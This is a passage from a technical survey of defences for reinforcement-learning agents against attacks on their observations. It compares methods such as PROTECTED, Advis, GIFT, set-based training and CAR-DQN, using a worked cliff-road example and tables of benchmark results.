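Computing C-ACoE requires the reward that an action would have earned in neighbouring states, which ordinary experience doesn't provide. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* therefore counts two extra networks, one to predict the accumulated error and one to predict rewards across the neighbourhood. Errors in the reward model directly affect the penalty. If its training data contain no crashes, it may predict a reward of 10 in both mirror states, and the cliff road will look safe.

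A3B adds the simulated attack. With ten sampled neighbours and 50 gradient steps for each, this takes 500 gradient steps per observation, although the ten searches can run in parallel. The result also depends on the quality of the surrogate, since PGD may miss the most disruptive observation and a real attacker may choose differently.

Both constructions assume that attackers want to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, and Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs are only as accurate as KL divergence is at measuring attack strength. KL divergence suits MAD, which maximises the same kind of divergence. An attacker who wants to reduce reward may prefer a slight change in steering beside a cliff to a complete reversal on open ground. A2B and A3B would give little weight to the state beside the cliff, even though a mistake there would lose the most reward.

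The most serious doubt about ACoE is whether its results can be reproduced. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou excluded it from the experiments in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026) because it did not converge after 2 million training steps. Too little training is unlikely to explain the failure, since Belaire and colleagues trained their robots for 900 episodes, or at most 900,000 steps at MuJoCo's usual limit of 1,000 per episode. Andam and colleagues used newer versions of the simulated robots and trained each method without an added smoothing penalty, and either change could have contributed. One failed attempt doesn't refute the original results, but it is a reason to trust them less than those of smoothing methods, which the same group trained successfully.

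### Preparing several policies and choosing among them later

All the objectives so far produce one policy, which must be cautious enough for strong attacks and still earn a good return when there are none. Liu and colleagues argue that this compromise is often unnecessary. A real attacker may have to break into well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can attack, and finding the worst attack is also difficult. Their method, PROTECTED, trains several policies and, after deployment, learns which one to use.

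The set should contain no dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. In the four-option example, the fenced road, which always gives a reward of 7, dominates staying at home. All three roads belong in the set, because each is the best choice for some rate of successful attacks.

PROTECTED finds such policies by training each new policy together with an attacker. The attacker looks for attacks under which the new policy does much better than every policy already in the set. The set is complete when no large improvement remains. The policies use an LSTM to remember past observations. Because the policies train on attacked episodes, the method isn't adversary-agnostic.

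After deployment, the agent draws one policy at random for each episode, observes the total reward, and makes successful policies more likely next time. Liu and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is closer to the decision theorists' definition than to RAD's. For $N$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

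$$2H\sqrt{\frac{N\ln N}{T}}+\text{Gap}$$

where Gap is the most that any policy outside the set could add against some attacker. With five policies, the first term is about $0.2H$ after 800 episodes. After ten it is $1.8H$, which guarantees nothing, since no episode can pay more than $H$.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against all possible policies within a reasonable number of episodes, and that in one environment with only two states and two actions, any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4. On the robot tasks, however, five policies were enough for good results, and three did nearly as well. Training took about twice as long as for PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL. On Walker2d, PROTECTED scored 6,319 without an attacker and 5,803 under PA-AD, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR-PPO.

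Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot take several episodes to learn which policy is safe, because it may crash in the first one. They tested PROTECTED under PA-AD with no adaptation and with ten episodes of adaptation. The last column repeats the scores Liu and colleagues published for full adaptation against their own attackers, which may be why some are lower than the scores after ten episodes.

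| Robot | A3B | PROTECTED, no adaptation | PROTECTED, ten episodes | PROTECTED, full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,478 | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,411 |
| Walker2d | 4,931 | 4,480 | 5,520 | 5,803 |
| Hopper | 2,580 | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,896 |
| Ant | 3,205 | 3,103 | 4,186 | 4,312 |

A3B did better than PROTECTED on all four robots when PROTECTED couldn't adapt, but after ten episodes PROTECTED did better on all four. Needing ten episodes to adapt is a minor drawback in a task where a bad episode only loses some reward. PROTECTED can also adapt to an attack that stops and starts. When Liu and colleagues switched the PA-AD attack on and off during a long series of episodes on Ant, PROTECTED got a higher average reward than WocaR-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO.

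In the cliff road task, PROTECTED starts with equal probabilities, so it has a one-in-three chance of taking the cliff road on its first trip. If every attack succeeds, its expected return on that trip is (−100 + 6 + 7)/3 = −29. Without an attacker, it gradually learns to prefer the cliff road, where its return is 10, higher than on any other road. An attacker who waits until it has learned this preference is likely to cause a crash on the first attacked trip.

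## Estimating and limiting harm over whole trajectories

CCER and C-ACoE compare rewards one step at a time, so both miss a crash that happens a step after the wrong turn. The return of a whole trajectory includes that crash however late it happens, but an agent that trains without attacked episodes has no returns under attack to measure. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* estimates those returns from clean episodes with a method called Adversarial Importance Sampling (Advis).

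### Reweighting clean episodes

Importance sampling estimates an average for one population from a sample of another. If young people make up 20% of voters but only 10% of a poll, the pollster counts each young person's answer twice. Advis weights clean trajectories the same way, counting one twice if an attack would make it twice as likely.

An observation attack changes how likely the agent is to take each action, but not what the action does. The environment's transition probabilities are therefore the same with and without an attack, and they cancel. The weight of a trajectory up to step $t$ contains only action probabilities:

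$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the episode, and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ gives the action probabilities under attack. The estimated return under attack, $\hat J$, is the average over episodes of each episode's return multiplied by its final weight.

Suppose an agent on the cliff road makes the correct turn with probability 0.9, and an attack reverses its probabilities. Its clean return is −1 and its attacked return is −89. A clean episode with the correct turn gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and one with the wrong turn gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. On average, the clean episodes then give the attacked return:

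$$0.9\cdot\tfrac19\cdot10+0.1\cdot9\cdot(-100)=1-90=-89$$

If the crash comes one step after the turn, the episode keeps its weight of 9, and only discounting changes the estimate. Advis can therefore count the delayed damage that CCER and C-ACoE miss. It also uses the rewards the agent received, so it needs neither a reward model nor a worst-case critic like WocaR-RL's.

Advis uses the worst-case probabilities that RADIAL computes from bounds on the policy's output. An action with a positive advantage gets its lowest possible probability, and any other action gets its highest. One weakness of this choice is that the advantages are clean ones, so Advis assumes an attacker who always pushes towards actions with low clean value, which isn't always the most damaging plan.

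The other weakness is that RADIAL picks the worst case separately for each action, so the probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, a one-dimensional action might follow a normal distribution whose mean the attack can move by up to two standard deviations either way. If the actions above the clean mean are good and the rest are bad, the worst-case probabilities add up to about 1.32. Over ten such steps, the average weight would be about 16, when it should be 1. The estimate is then not the return of any real policy, although Andam and colleagues describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent.

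### Three losses

Advis adds one of three losses to the ordinary PPO loss. With $J$ for the clean return, they are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{worst}}=-\hat J,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{squared}}=(J-\hat J)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{drop}}=\max(0,\,J-\hat J)$$

The table shows their values for an agent that makes the correct turn with probability 0.9 on every road, if the estimates are exact.

| Option | Clean return | Attacked return | Worst-case loss | Squared loss | Drop loss |
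|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff road | −1 | −89 | 89 | 7,744 | 88 |
| Inland road | 7.8 | 6.2 | −6.2 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Fenced road | 7 | 7 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared loss and the drop loss measure regret under attack, so only the PPO loss distinguishes the fenced road from staying at home. The squared loss also penalises estimates above the clean return, which can occur by chance while the agent explores early in training, whereas the drop loss ignores them. No loss did best on all three robots in Andam and colleagues' ablations, so a designer has to choose the loss for each task.

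### When the batch contains no crash

The estimate of −89 is an average over many batches of episodes. In a batch of 20 clean episodes, there is a 12% chance that the agent never takes the wrong turn. The program then has no record of the crash, and the cliff road looks safe.

The next table compares the ordinary estimate with a weighted one, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes.

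| Wrong turns in 20 episodes | Probability | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | −43.9 | −79.1 |
| 2 | 29% | −89 | −89 |
| 3 | 19% | −134.1 | −92.8 |

With three wrong turns, the ordinary estimate is lower than any return possible on the road. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of returns in the batch, and it is much steadier once the batch contains a crash. However, it is biased, and it is worse than the ordinary estimate when the batch has no crash.

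The problem grows as the agent improves. If the agent takes the wrong turn only 1% of the time, 82% of batches contain no crash, and the defender needs about 210 episodes per batch to bring that share back down to 12%. Advis does not train a critic, but like WocaR-RL's critic, it can only learn about mistakes that occur in clean episodes.

### Long episodes

A trajectory's weight is the product of the weights at each step, so small differences compound. Suppose an attack makes each action the agent took either 10% more likely or 10% less likely, with equal probability. The variance of the trajectory's weight is 0.01 after one step and about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, the usual episode length for a simulated robot. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name.

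One remedy is to weight each reward only by the importance ratios for actions up to that step, because later actions can't have affected it. This per-decision estimate usually varies less than the ordinary one, but not always. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) includes a two-step example in which the per-decision estimate has a variance of 0.2448 and the ordinary estimate has a variance of 0.12. The second step's ratio is small whenever its reward is large, and the two partly cancel in the ordinary estimate, which lowers its variance.

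Advis offers a per-decision estimate, a weighted one, and one that combines both ideas. At each step $t$, the combined estimate gives episode $i$ a share $w_{i,t}$ of the total weight, and uses these shares to average the rewards of that step:

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\rho_{i,t}}{\rho_{1,t}+\dots+\rho_{N,t}},\qquad \hat J=\sum_t\gamma^t\big(w_{1,t}\,r_{1,t}+\dots+w_{N,t}\,r_{N,t}\big)$$

In the ablations, the two weighted versions generally produced more robust agents than the per-decision estimate, especially against the most damaging attackers. The combined version's results varied the least. Dividing by the sum of the weights also corrects for worst-case probabilities that add up to more than 1, which may partly explain these results.

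Advis also computes its estimates over short windows of consecutive steps. In the 10% example, the variance is only about 0.9 after 64 steps. But a window may end between a wrong turn and the crash it causes. If the weights restart in the next window, the crash counts only as often as it happens in clean play. Advis can instead carry the weight over from the previous window, so that the crash counts fully. The gradient still stops at the edge of the window, so this part of the loss doesn't push the agent to change the turn that caused the crash.

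Two further measures limit the weights. First, the attack budget starts at zero and reaches its full size after 75% of training, so clean and worst-case probabilities are similar at first and the policy has time to become less sensitive before the budget is large. Second, the program can cap the weights, but a cap understates rare disasters. With a cap of 5, the average estimate for the cliff road would be −49 instead of −89.

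*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2018) had already addressed the same difficulty more formally. It derives a high-confidence bound for the estimate, which Advis lacks, to account for the estimate's variance when an agent reuses old trajectories in ordinary training.

### What Advis costs to train

Andam and colleagues timed each method on Half Cheetah. Advis took 0.74 times as long as ordinary PPO, smoothing 1.86, RADIAL 2.03, WocaR-PPO 2.11, ATLA 2.14 and PA-ATLA 3.87. Advis ran five copies of the environment in parallel and used larger batches, while the other defences ran two copies. With batches nearly the same size as theirs, Advis took 1.42 times as long as PPO.

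Advis needs less computation than ATLA and PA-ATLA because it trains no attacker. Its saving over RADIAL probably comes from the implementation rather than the method, since Advis needs the same bounds as RADIAL and also has to compute the weights. Advis also had the highest worst score on all three robots in its own comparison.

### How fast trajectories separate

Other methods limit how far a disturbance can move the agent from its usual trajectory, without estimating the lost return. They assume that nearby trajectories earn similar rewards.

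Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly a tiny disturbance can grow. They trained an agent to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then changed the starting angle of its torso by 0.0005 degrees. After 50 steps the robot was on a clearly different trajectory, and the total reward varied widely between such runs. This experiment changes the true state directly, while an observation attack changes it only through the agent's actions. When a false observation changes an action, the next true state is slightly different, and that difference can grow in the same way.

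The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures the rate of growth. For a trajectory $s_t$ and a disturbed one $\hat s_t$, it is

$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\hat s_0\to s_0}\ \frac1t\ln\frac{|s_t-\hat s_t|}{|s_0-\hat s_0|}$$

The gap between the trajectories changes roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$, so they converge if $\lambda$ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive, until the limits of the system stop them. When Young and Pugeault ran the simulated systems without control, $\lambda$ was zero, so the trained policies caused the instability.

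Their remedy is a penalty for Dreamer V3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on trajectories the model predicts. The model has some randomness, so repeated predictions from one state differ. The program makes three predictions and adds up how much they spread:

$$\mathcal L_\lambda=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\text{Var}(S_t)+\text{Var}(H_t)\big]$$

$S_t$ contains the three predicted states at step $t$, and $H_t$ contains the model's three internal summaries of the past. Training adds this penalty to Dreamer's usual loss. The method needs neither an attacker nor an attack budget. However, the spread also reflects the model's uncertainty and the randomness of the agent's actions, and three predictions over 15 steps give only a rough estimate of an exponent that describes long-run behavior.

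| Task | Exponent, Dreamer | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, Dreamer | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
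| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative in only one. In Walker Walk, a gap of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 57 steps without the penalty and 66 with it, a delay of only nine steps.

Young and Pugeault then added random noise to the observations in every task except Pointmass. The penalty improved the reward in four of the six tasks and made little difference in Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. These results match the changes in the exponents poorly. Walker Stand's exponent fell by far the most of the six, but its reward under noise did not improve, while Cartpole Swingup's reward improved even though its exponent rose. Young and Pugeault did not test the trained agents against deliberate attacks, so the evidence that the penalty helps against them is indirect.

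### Training an agent to return to one trajectory

A later method by the same researchers reduces the exponent much further. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, start with a finished policy and record 128 clean episodes. The one with the highest reward becomes the reference trajectory. They then continue training with a new reward that replaces the task's own:

$$\hat R(o_t,o_{t+1})=\frac{1}{\big(\kappa\,\lVert o_{t+1}-\tau(o_t)\rVert\big)^2+1}$$

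The target $\tau(o_t)$ is the point on the reference trajectory immediately after the one closest to the current observation. The reward is 1 when the agent lands exactly on the target and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the constant $\kappa$. An agent that drifts off course therefore earns more reward by returning to the trajectory.

With soft actor-critic (SAC), the exponent dropped by a factor of 8 to 56 in six walking and standing tasks. In Humanoid Walk it dropped from 0.1918 to 0.0034, and the reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940, because the ordinary agent sometimes fell over. With PPO, the exponent dropped by at most a factor of about 3, and it rose in one task.

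PPO's results in Humanoid Stand show that stable behaviour can be useless. The exponent fell from 0.0116 to 0.0036, but the reward also fell, from 83.5 to 13.3 out of a possible 1,000. The original agent had barely learned to stand, so even its best episode was a poor reference.

A good reference can also be dangerous. In the four-option example, the episode with the highest clean reward is a successful trip along the cliff road. GIFT would train the agent to follow that trip as closely as possible, because GIFT's reward does not depend on the road's distance from the edge.

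### Passing whole sets through the network

A training penalty can also limit how much a false observation changes the action, which is the first step of the process. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) pass the entire neighbourhood of a state through the network at once and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. The approach extends *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), which trains ordinary networks on sets of inputs.

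The sets are zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ of directions in which they extend:

$$\langle c,G\rangle=\{\,c+G\beta:\ \text{every component of }\beta\text{ lies between }-1\text{ and }1\,\}$$

The neighbourhood of a state $s$ is the zonotope with centre $s$ and $G=\epsilon I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Unlike interval bounds, a zonotope records which quantities depend on the same input. For example, if $x=0.5+0.1\beta$, then $x-x$ is exactly 0 because the $\beta$ terms cancel. The network's linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. At each nonlinear layer, the program replaces the curve with a straight line and adds enough width to cover the error, so the final set contains every action an attacker could trigger.

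The training algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a critic estimates Q-values and an actor learns to choose actions with high ones. At the centre of the set, the actor's update is the usual one. For the set as a whole, Wendl and colleagues add the penalty

$$\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\sum_j\ln(\text{width of the set in action component } j)$$

Halving a width lowers the sum by $\ln 2\approx0.69$, however narrow the set is. The squared penalty in SA-PPO, by contrast, has almost no effect once the differences are small. The agent acts on clean observations throughout training, so the method is adversary-agnostic with an assumed budget.

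A second version, SA-SC, also passes the sets through the critic and penalises the range of Q-values instead of the range of actions, which is closer to penalising damage. On the fenced road, both turns earn the same reward, so the Q-values don't vary even when the actions vary widely, and no penalty is needed.

But SA-SC also trains the critic to keep its range of values small. If the weight on this objective is too high, the critic gives neighbouring states similar values even when one of them is disastrous. In the experiments, a critic weight of 1 hurt performance under small perturbations and made training unreliable. With a weight of 0.01, the critic's values reflected more of the effect of noise, and the actor became more cautious and more robust. Weights below 0.01 made the results worse again.

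### Guarantees for a whole trajectory

Wendl and colleagues judge their agents by a guaranteed minimum return. For each step of the episode, a program called CORA computes a set containing every state the system could reach from the initial state under any attack within the budget. The guarantee is the sum of the worst rewards in each set. The calculation requires the system's exact equations, so the tests used small systems such as a pendulum, two simplified quadrotors and a vehicle steering around an obstacle.

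The set-based agents kept their guarantees at attack budgets up to nine times as large as the other agents could withstand. Agents trained on particular attacks did better against those attacks, but their guaranteed returns were no better than an ordinary agent's. Part of the set-based agents' lead may exist because their networks are easier to analyse, since loose calculations also lower the guarantee. In the obstacle task, CORA verified the set-based agent in 2 seconds and the ordinary agent in 423 seconds. Still, three other verification programs also verified the set-based agent, and only one of them could verify the ordinary agent, so the gain isn't specific to one method of calculation.

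The agents behave more slowly as a result. The quadrotor with the strongest guarantee under large attacks took longer to reach its target height, and did worse than an ordinary agent under small perturbations. Training also takes longer. On the small tasks, it took less than twice as long as ordinary training when only the actions were penalised, and about four to five times as long with SA-SC. On Hopper, the simpler version took almost eight times as long. No existing program can compute a guarantee for Hopper, so the evidence there is limited to tests with random noise and the MAD attack, which the set-based agent withstood better than the other agents.

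Despite the guarantees, the training penalty covers only one step at a time. The sets that follow a whole trajectory are used in verification, after training. On the cliff road, the penalty on actions has the same limits as other forms of smoothing.

### Do close trajectories mean small losses?

Closeness does limit damage if rewards change gradually. Suppose two trajectories start a distance $\delta$ apart, the gap grows by at most a factor of $e^\lambda$ per step, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The difference between their returns is then at most

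$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L\,\delta\,e^{\lambda t}=\frac{L\,\delta}{1-\gamma e^{\lambda}}$$

This sum is finite only if $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$ (about 0.01 when $\gamma=0.99$), so that discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the gap grows. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves a result of this kind and shows that, above the threshold, the bound on the loss is proportional to $\delta^p$, with $p=-\ln\gamma/\lambda$. For Walker Walk with the Dreamer penalty, $p$ is about 0.07 at this discount factor, so a disturbance ten times smaller lowers the bound by only 15%.

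By this standard, most Dreamer agents remained too unstable even with the penalty. Only the Pointmass agent had an exponent below 0.01, whereas GIFT brought SAC's exponent below that threshold in five of six tasks. The bound covers a single disturbance, but an attacker can add a new one at every step. With the Pointmass agent's exponent of −0.0275, repeated disturbances of equal size in the same direction could build up a gap about 37 times as large as one disturbance.

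The bound also fails when a small change in position causes a sudden loss. Suppose a car drives 0.2 metres from a cliff edge, and an attack can move it up to 0.3 metres off its path. The exponent is negative because small disturbances die out, but the attack can still push the car over the edge and reduce its return from 10 to −100. On an open field, an attack might move the car 5 metres off its path without changing its return of 8. A penalty on the distance between trajectories would favour driving near the cliff, because the car deviates less there. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that costs have no sudden jumps.

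This problem can show up in the obstacle task, where the reward drops by 1 as soon as the vehicle enters the obstacle, but not in the quadrotor and pendulum tests, where the reward falls in proportion to the distance from a target. To verify the obstacle task's agent, Wendl and colleagues had to show that the vehicle's set of possible positions never touched the obstacle, and whether it does depends on the route as well as the size of the set.

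## Whether the best policy can also be robust

Most of the defended agents so far earned less than an undefended agent on clean observations in at least one task. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a task may have no policy that does well both with and without an attacker. The rest may come from training methods that fail to find such a policy when one exists.

### A task with no best policy under attack

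In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy has the highest value in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that there may be no such policy under attack. Their proof uses the three-state environment, in which an attacker can show any state in place of any other. The right action gives a reward of 1 at every step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ always choosing it has a value of 100. The table shows the value of four policies, each under its most damaging attacker.

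| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random actions | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always take action 1 in all three states. If it ever took action 2 in state 1, the attacker could show it state 1 when it was in state 2 or 3 and make it sometimes take action 2 there too. But a policy that always takes action 1 never leaves state 1 and earns nothing there, while random actions earn 50. So no policy is best in every state. No deterministic policy does as well as the random one in every state either, although one always would in an ordinary Markov decision process.

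A best policy does exist in this example if the designer fixes how likely each starting state is, because there are finitely many deterministic attackers and the worst-case value changes continuously with the action probabilities. When all three starts are equally likely, for instance, always taking action 1 averages 67, which beats random actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for another definition of optimality, or for policies that use the agent's history. Robustness still conflicts with clean return, because only the best clean policy earns 100 from every state without an attacker, and it earns nothing under attack.

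### When neighbouring states share a best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such conflicts are rare in complex tasks. Let $Q^*$ be the Q-function of the best clean policy. Their consistency assumption is that, for every state $s$ and every state $\hat s$ in its neighbourhood,

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

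Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can only show the agent states that call for the same action as the true state. Under this assumption, they prove that the policy that is best without an attack is also best under the strongest attacker, from every starting state.

The agent takes the best action for the false state, which is also a best action for the true state, so it still earns the highest possible clean value. No other policy can earn more under attack, because a policy under attack is another way of choosing actions in the same environment. In this case, making the agent robust does not reduce its clean return.

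In the four-option example, the fenced road satisfies the assumption because both turns give a reward of 7, so either is optimal in each mirror-image state. The inland and cliff roads violate it at their forks, where the mirror-image states require opposite turns. Both violations count the same under the assumption, although a wrong turn reduces the reward by 2 on the inland road and by 110 on the cliff road.

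A more useful condition is that taking the best action for any neighbouring state loses at most $\kappa$ in the true state. By the earlier formula for lost return, each step under attack then adds at most $\kappa$ to the loss, so the best clean policy loses at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The consistency assumption is the special case $\kappa=0$.

With all four options open, the best clean policy takes the cliff road and earns 10. Under the most damaging attacker, no policy can earn more than 7, and every policy that reaches 7 also earns 7 without an attacker. Full robustness therefore lowers clean return by 3, whatever the training method. If the fenced road gave a return of 11 instead, the best clean policy would take it, and the forks on the other roads would no longer matter. This trade-off depends on whether the agent's best route passes through a violation and how much a wrong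 action loses there.

### Why a low average error isn't enough

Even if the best clean policy is robust, agents trained to find it are fragile. Li and colleagues trace this fragility to how training measures error.

Suppose an agent can be at any of 1,000 positions in a row. Going forward is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0 at every position, so the consistency assumption holds. A network has learned these 2,000 values perfectly except at ten positions (50, 150 and so on up to 950), where it gives stopping a value of 2. Its average error is only 0.01, and without an attacker the agent chooses wrongly at 1% of positions. But an attacker who can shift the reported position by up to 50 can always change it to one of those ten, and so can stop the agent anywhere.

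A second network is wrong by 0.4 on every value, so its average error is 40 times that of the first network. But its value for going forward is never below 0.6 and its value for stopping is never above 0.4, so it chooses correctly at every position and no attack can change its action. Its largest error is 0.4, compared with 2 for the first network, and a largest error below half the gap between the two actions' true values guarantees the right choice.

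Li and colleagues prove a general version. In one environment, a Q-function can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ on average and wrong in very few states, yet almost every state has a neighbour that misleads the agent. If the largest error is small instead, the only vulnerable states are in a band about $2\epsilon$ wide around the point where the best action switches. The band never disappears, because the environment violates the consistency assumption there.

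$Q^*$ is unknown in practice, so training uses the Bellman error, which is the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the largest Bellman error is $e$, then $Q$ differs from $Q^*$ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, since each step adds at most $e$ and discounting shrinks what later steps contribute. A small average Bellman error doesn't guarantee this. The largest error must also be very small to guarantee that $Q$ ranks the actions correctly. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a gap of 1 between the actions' values, it would have to stay below 0.005.

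### The CAR-DQN loss

No program can check the Bellman error in every state, so Li and colleagues minimise a substitute. Their method is CAR-DQN, for "consistent adversarial robust" DQN. For each recorded step $i$ in a batch, it computes the largest error in the neighbourhood,

$$f_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Big|$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slightly older copy of the network. The loss is a weighted sum of these errors:

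$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\alpha_i f_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{f_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\lambda}}$$

Larger errors get more weight: with $\lambda=1$, errors of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. A very small $\lambda$ keeps only the worst step in the batch, and a very large one gives a plain average. Either projected gradient descent or interval bounds can supply the maximum over the neighbourhood. The agent acts on clean observations throughout, so the method is adversary-agnostic, though it assumes an attack budget.

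Computing the true Bellman error at $\hat s$ would require the reward and next state that follow from $\hat s$, but the agent acted in $s_i$. CAR-DQN's formula therefore uses the reward and next state from $s_i$, which trains the network to give the whole neighbourhood the same Q-values. Li and colleagues show that the error from this substitution is at most proportional to $\epsilon$ when rewards and transitions change smoothly between states.

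Action values don't change smoothly at the cliff road's fork. A left turn there is worth 10 in one mirror state and −100 in the other, and the single value that minimizes the largest error is −45. If the training data include both outcomes, the agent learns to value both turns at −45 and avoids the cliff road. The loss can therefore change the agent's route in a case that its theory excludes.

### Atari results from 2024

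Li and colleagues started every defended agent from the same trained DQN and continued training for 4.5 million steps. All four defences use convex relaxation. They attacked the agents with ten-step PGD and with MinBest, an older attack that also tries to change the top-ranked action, using a budget of 1/255. Each cell gives the clean score and the lower of the two attacked scores.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
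|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 |
| Bank Heist | 1,317 / 0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 1,350 / 1,347 |
| Road Runner | 41,492 / 0 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 43,686 / 45,636 | 49,398 / 47,526 |

CAR-DQN's score barely dropped under attack. Without attacks, it outscored the ordinary agent in two games, perhaps partly because of the extra training. Its lead over RADIAL-DQN was small except in Road Runner. PGD and MinBest are also weaker attacks than PA-AD.

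Li and colleagues take the close match between CAR-DQN's clean and attacked scores as support for their theory. A match alone is weak evidence, since SA-DQN's clean and attacked scores also match in Freeway, at about 10% below the ordinary agent's clean score. CAR-DQN's results are more convincing because its clean scores are also high.

Li and colleagues' ablation is weaker evidence that agents must be trained on the largest Bellman error. Agents trained on the ordinary average error, but also without the search over each neighbourhood, scored −21 in Pong and zero in the other three games under the stronger attack. With the search kept and a plain average taken over the batch, the attacked scores were 20.7 in Pong, 30.9 in Freeway, 1,314 in Bank Heist and 36,740 in Road Runner. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the neighbourhood search, a form of smoothing. Giving large errors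 extra weight helped mainly in Road Runner, where it raised the score to 48,050. Training on only the worst step in each batch lowered the Road Runner score to 24,540.

CAR-DQN also protects less well against attacks larger than those it was trained for. In Road Runner, when agents trained for 1/255 faced PGD at 3/255, CAR-DQN scored 28,588 and RADIAL-DQN scored 42,162. When both were trained for 3/255, CAR-DQN scored higher, with 43,578 against 35,082.

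### Extending the theory to policies

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the consistency assumption into a limit on the attacker. In its "intrinsic" state-adversarial model, an attacker may show the agent only neighbouring states that have the same best action as the true state. The best clean policy is then robust by definition. On the cliff road, this rule would forbid the attack that causes the crash, so the theorem's value depends on how rarely real attackers can break the rule.

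The larger addition concerns methods such as PPO, which learn action probabilities directly. Li and colleagues rewrite PPO's objective as a discrepancy between two sets of action probabilities, averaged over states. Again, the average can be small even when the discrepancy is large in a few scattered states, which an attacker can show to the agent. They propose minimising the largest discrepancy instead, which they call the infinity measurement error for both Q-functions and policies. Their algorithm, CAR-PPO, follows the gradient of a substitute for this error and extends the approach to simulated robots with continuous actions.

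The theory assumes a finite number of actions. With continuous actions, neighbouring states rarely have exactly the same best action. Suppose a car should steer by one degree for every 10 centimetres it is off centre. A sensor error of 5 centimetres then makes the steering wrong by half a degree. The intrinsic model would exclude any false report of the car's offset, even a harmless one. The bound with $\kappa$ suits this case better, because a steering error of half a degree usually does little harm.

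### Why training still ends at different policies

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025) examines why robust agents still lose clean return if optimality and robustness agree in theory. It compares ordinary PPO with maximin training, which maximises return under the strongest attacker. In the intrinsic model, both have the same best policy. But gradient training stops wherever small changes to the policy no longer help, and the two methods stop at different policies. Ordinary training tends to reach fragile policies with a high clean return, and maximin training reaches more robust policies with a much lower one.

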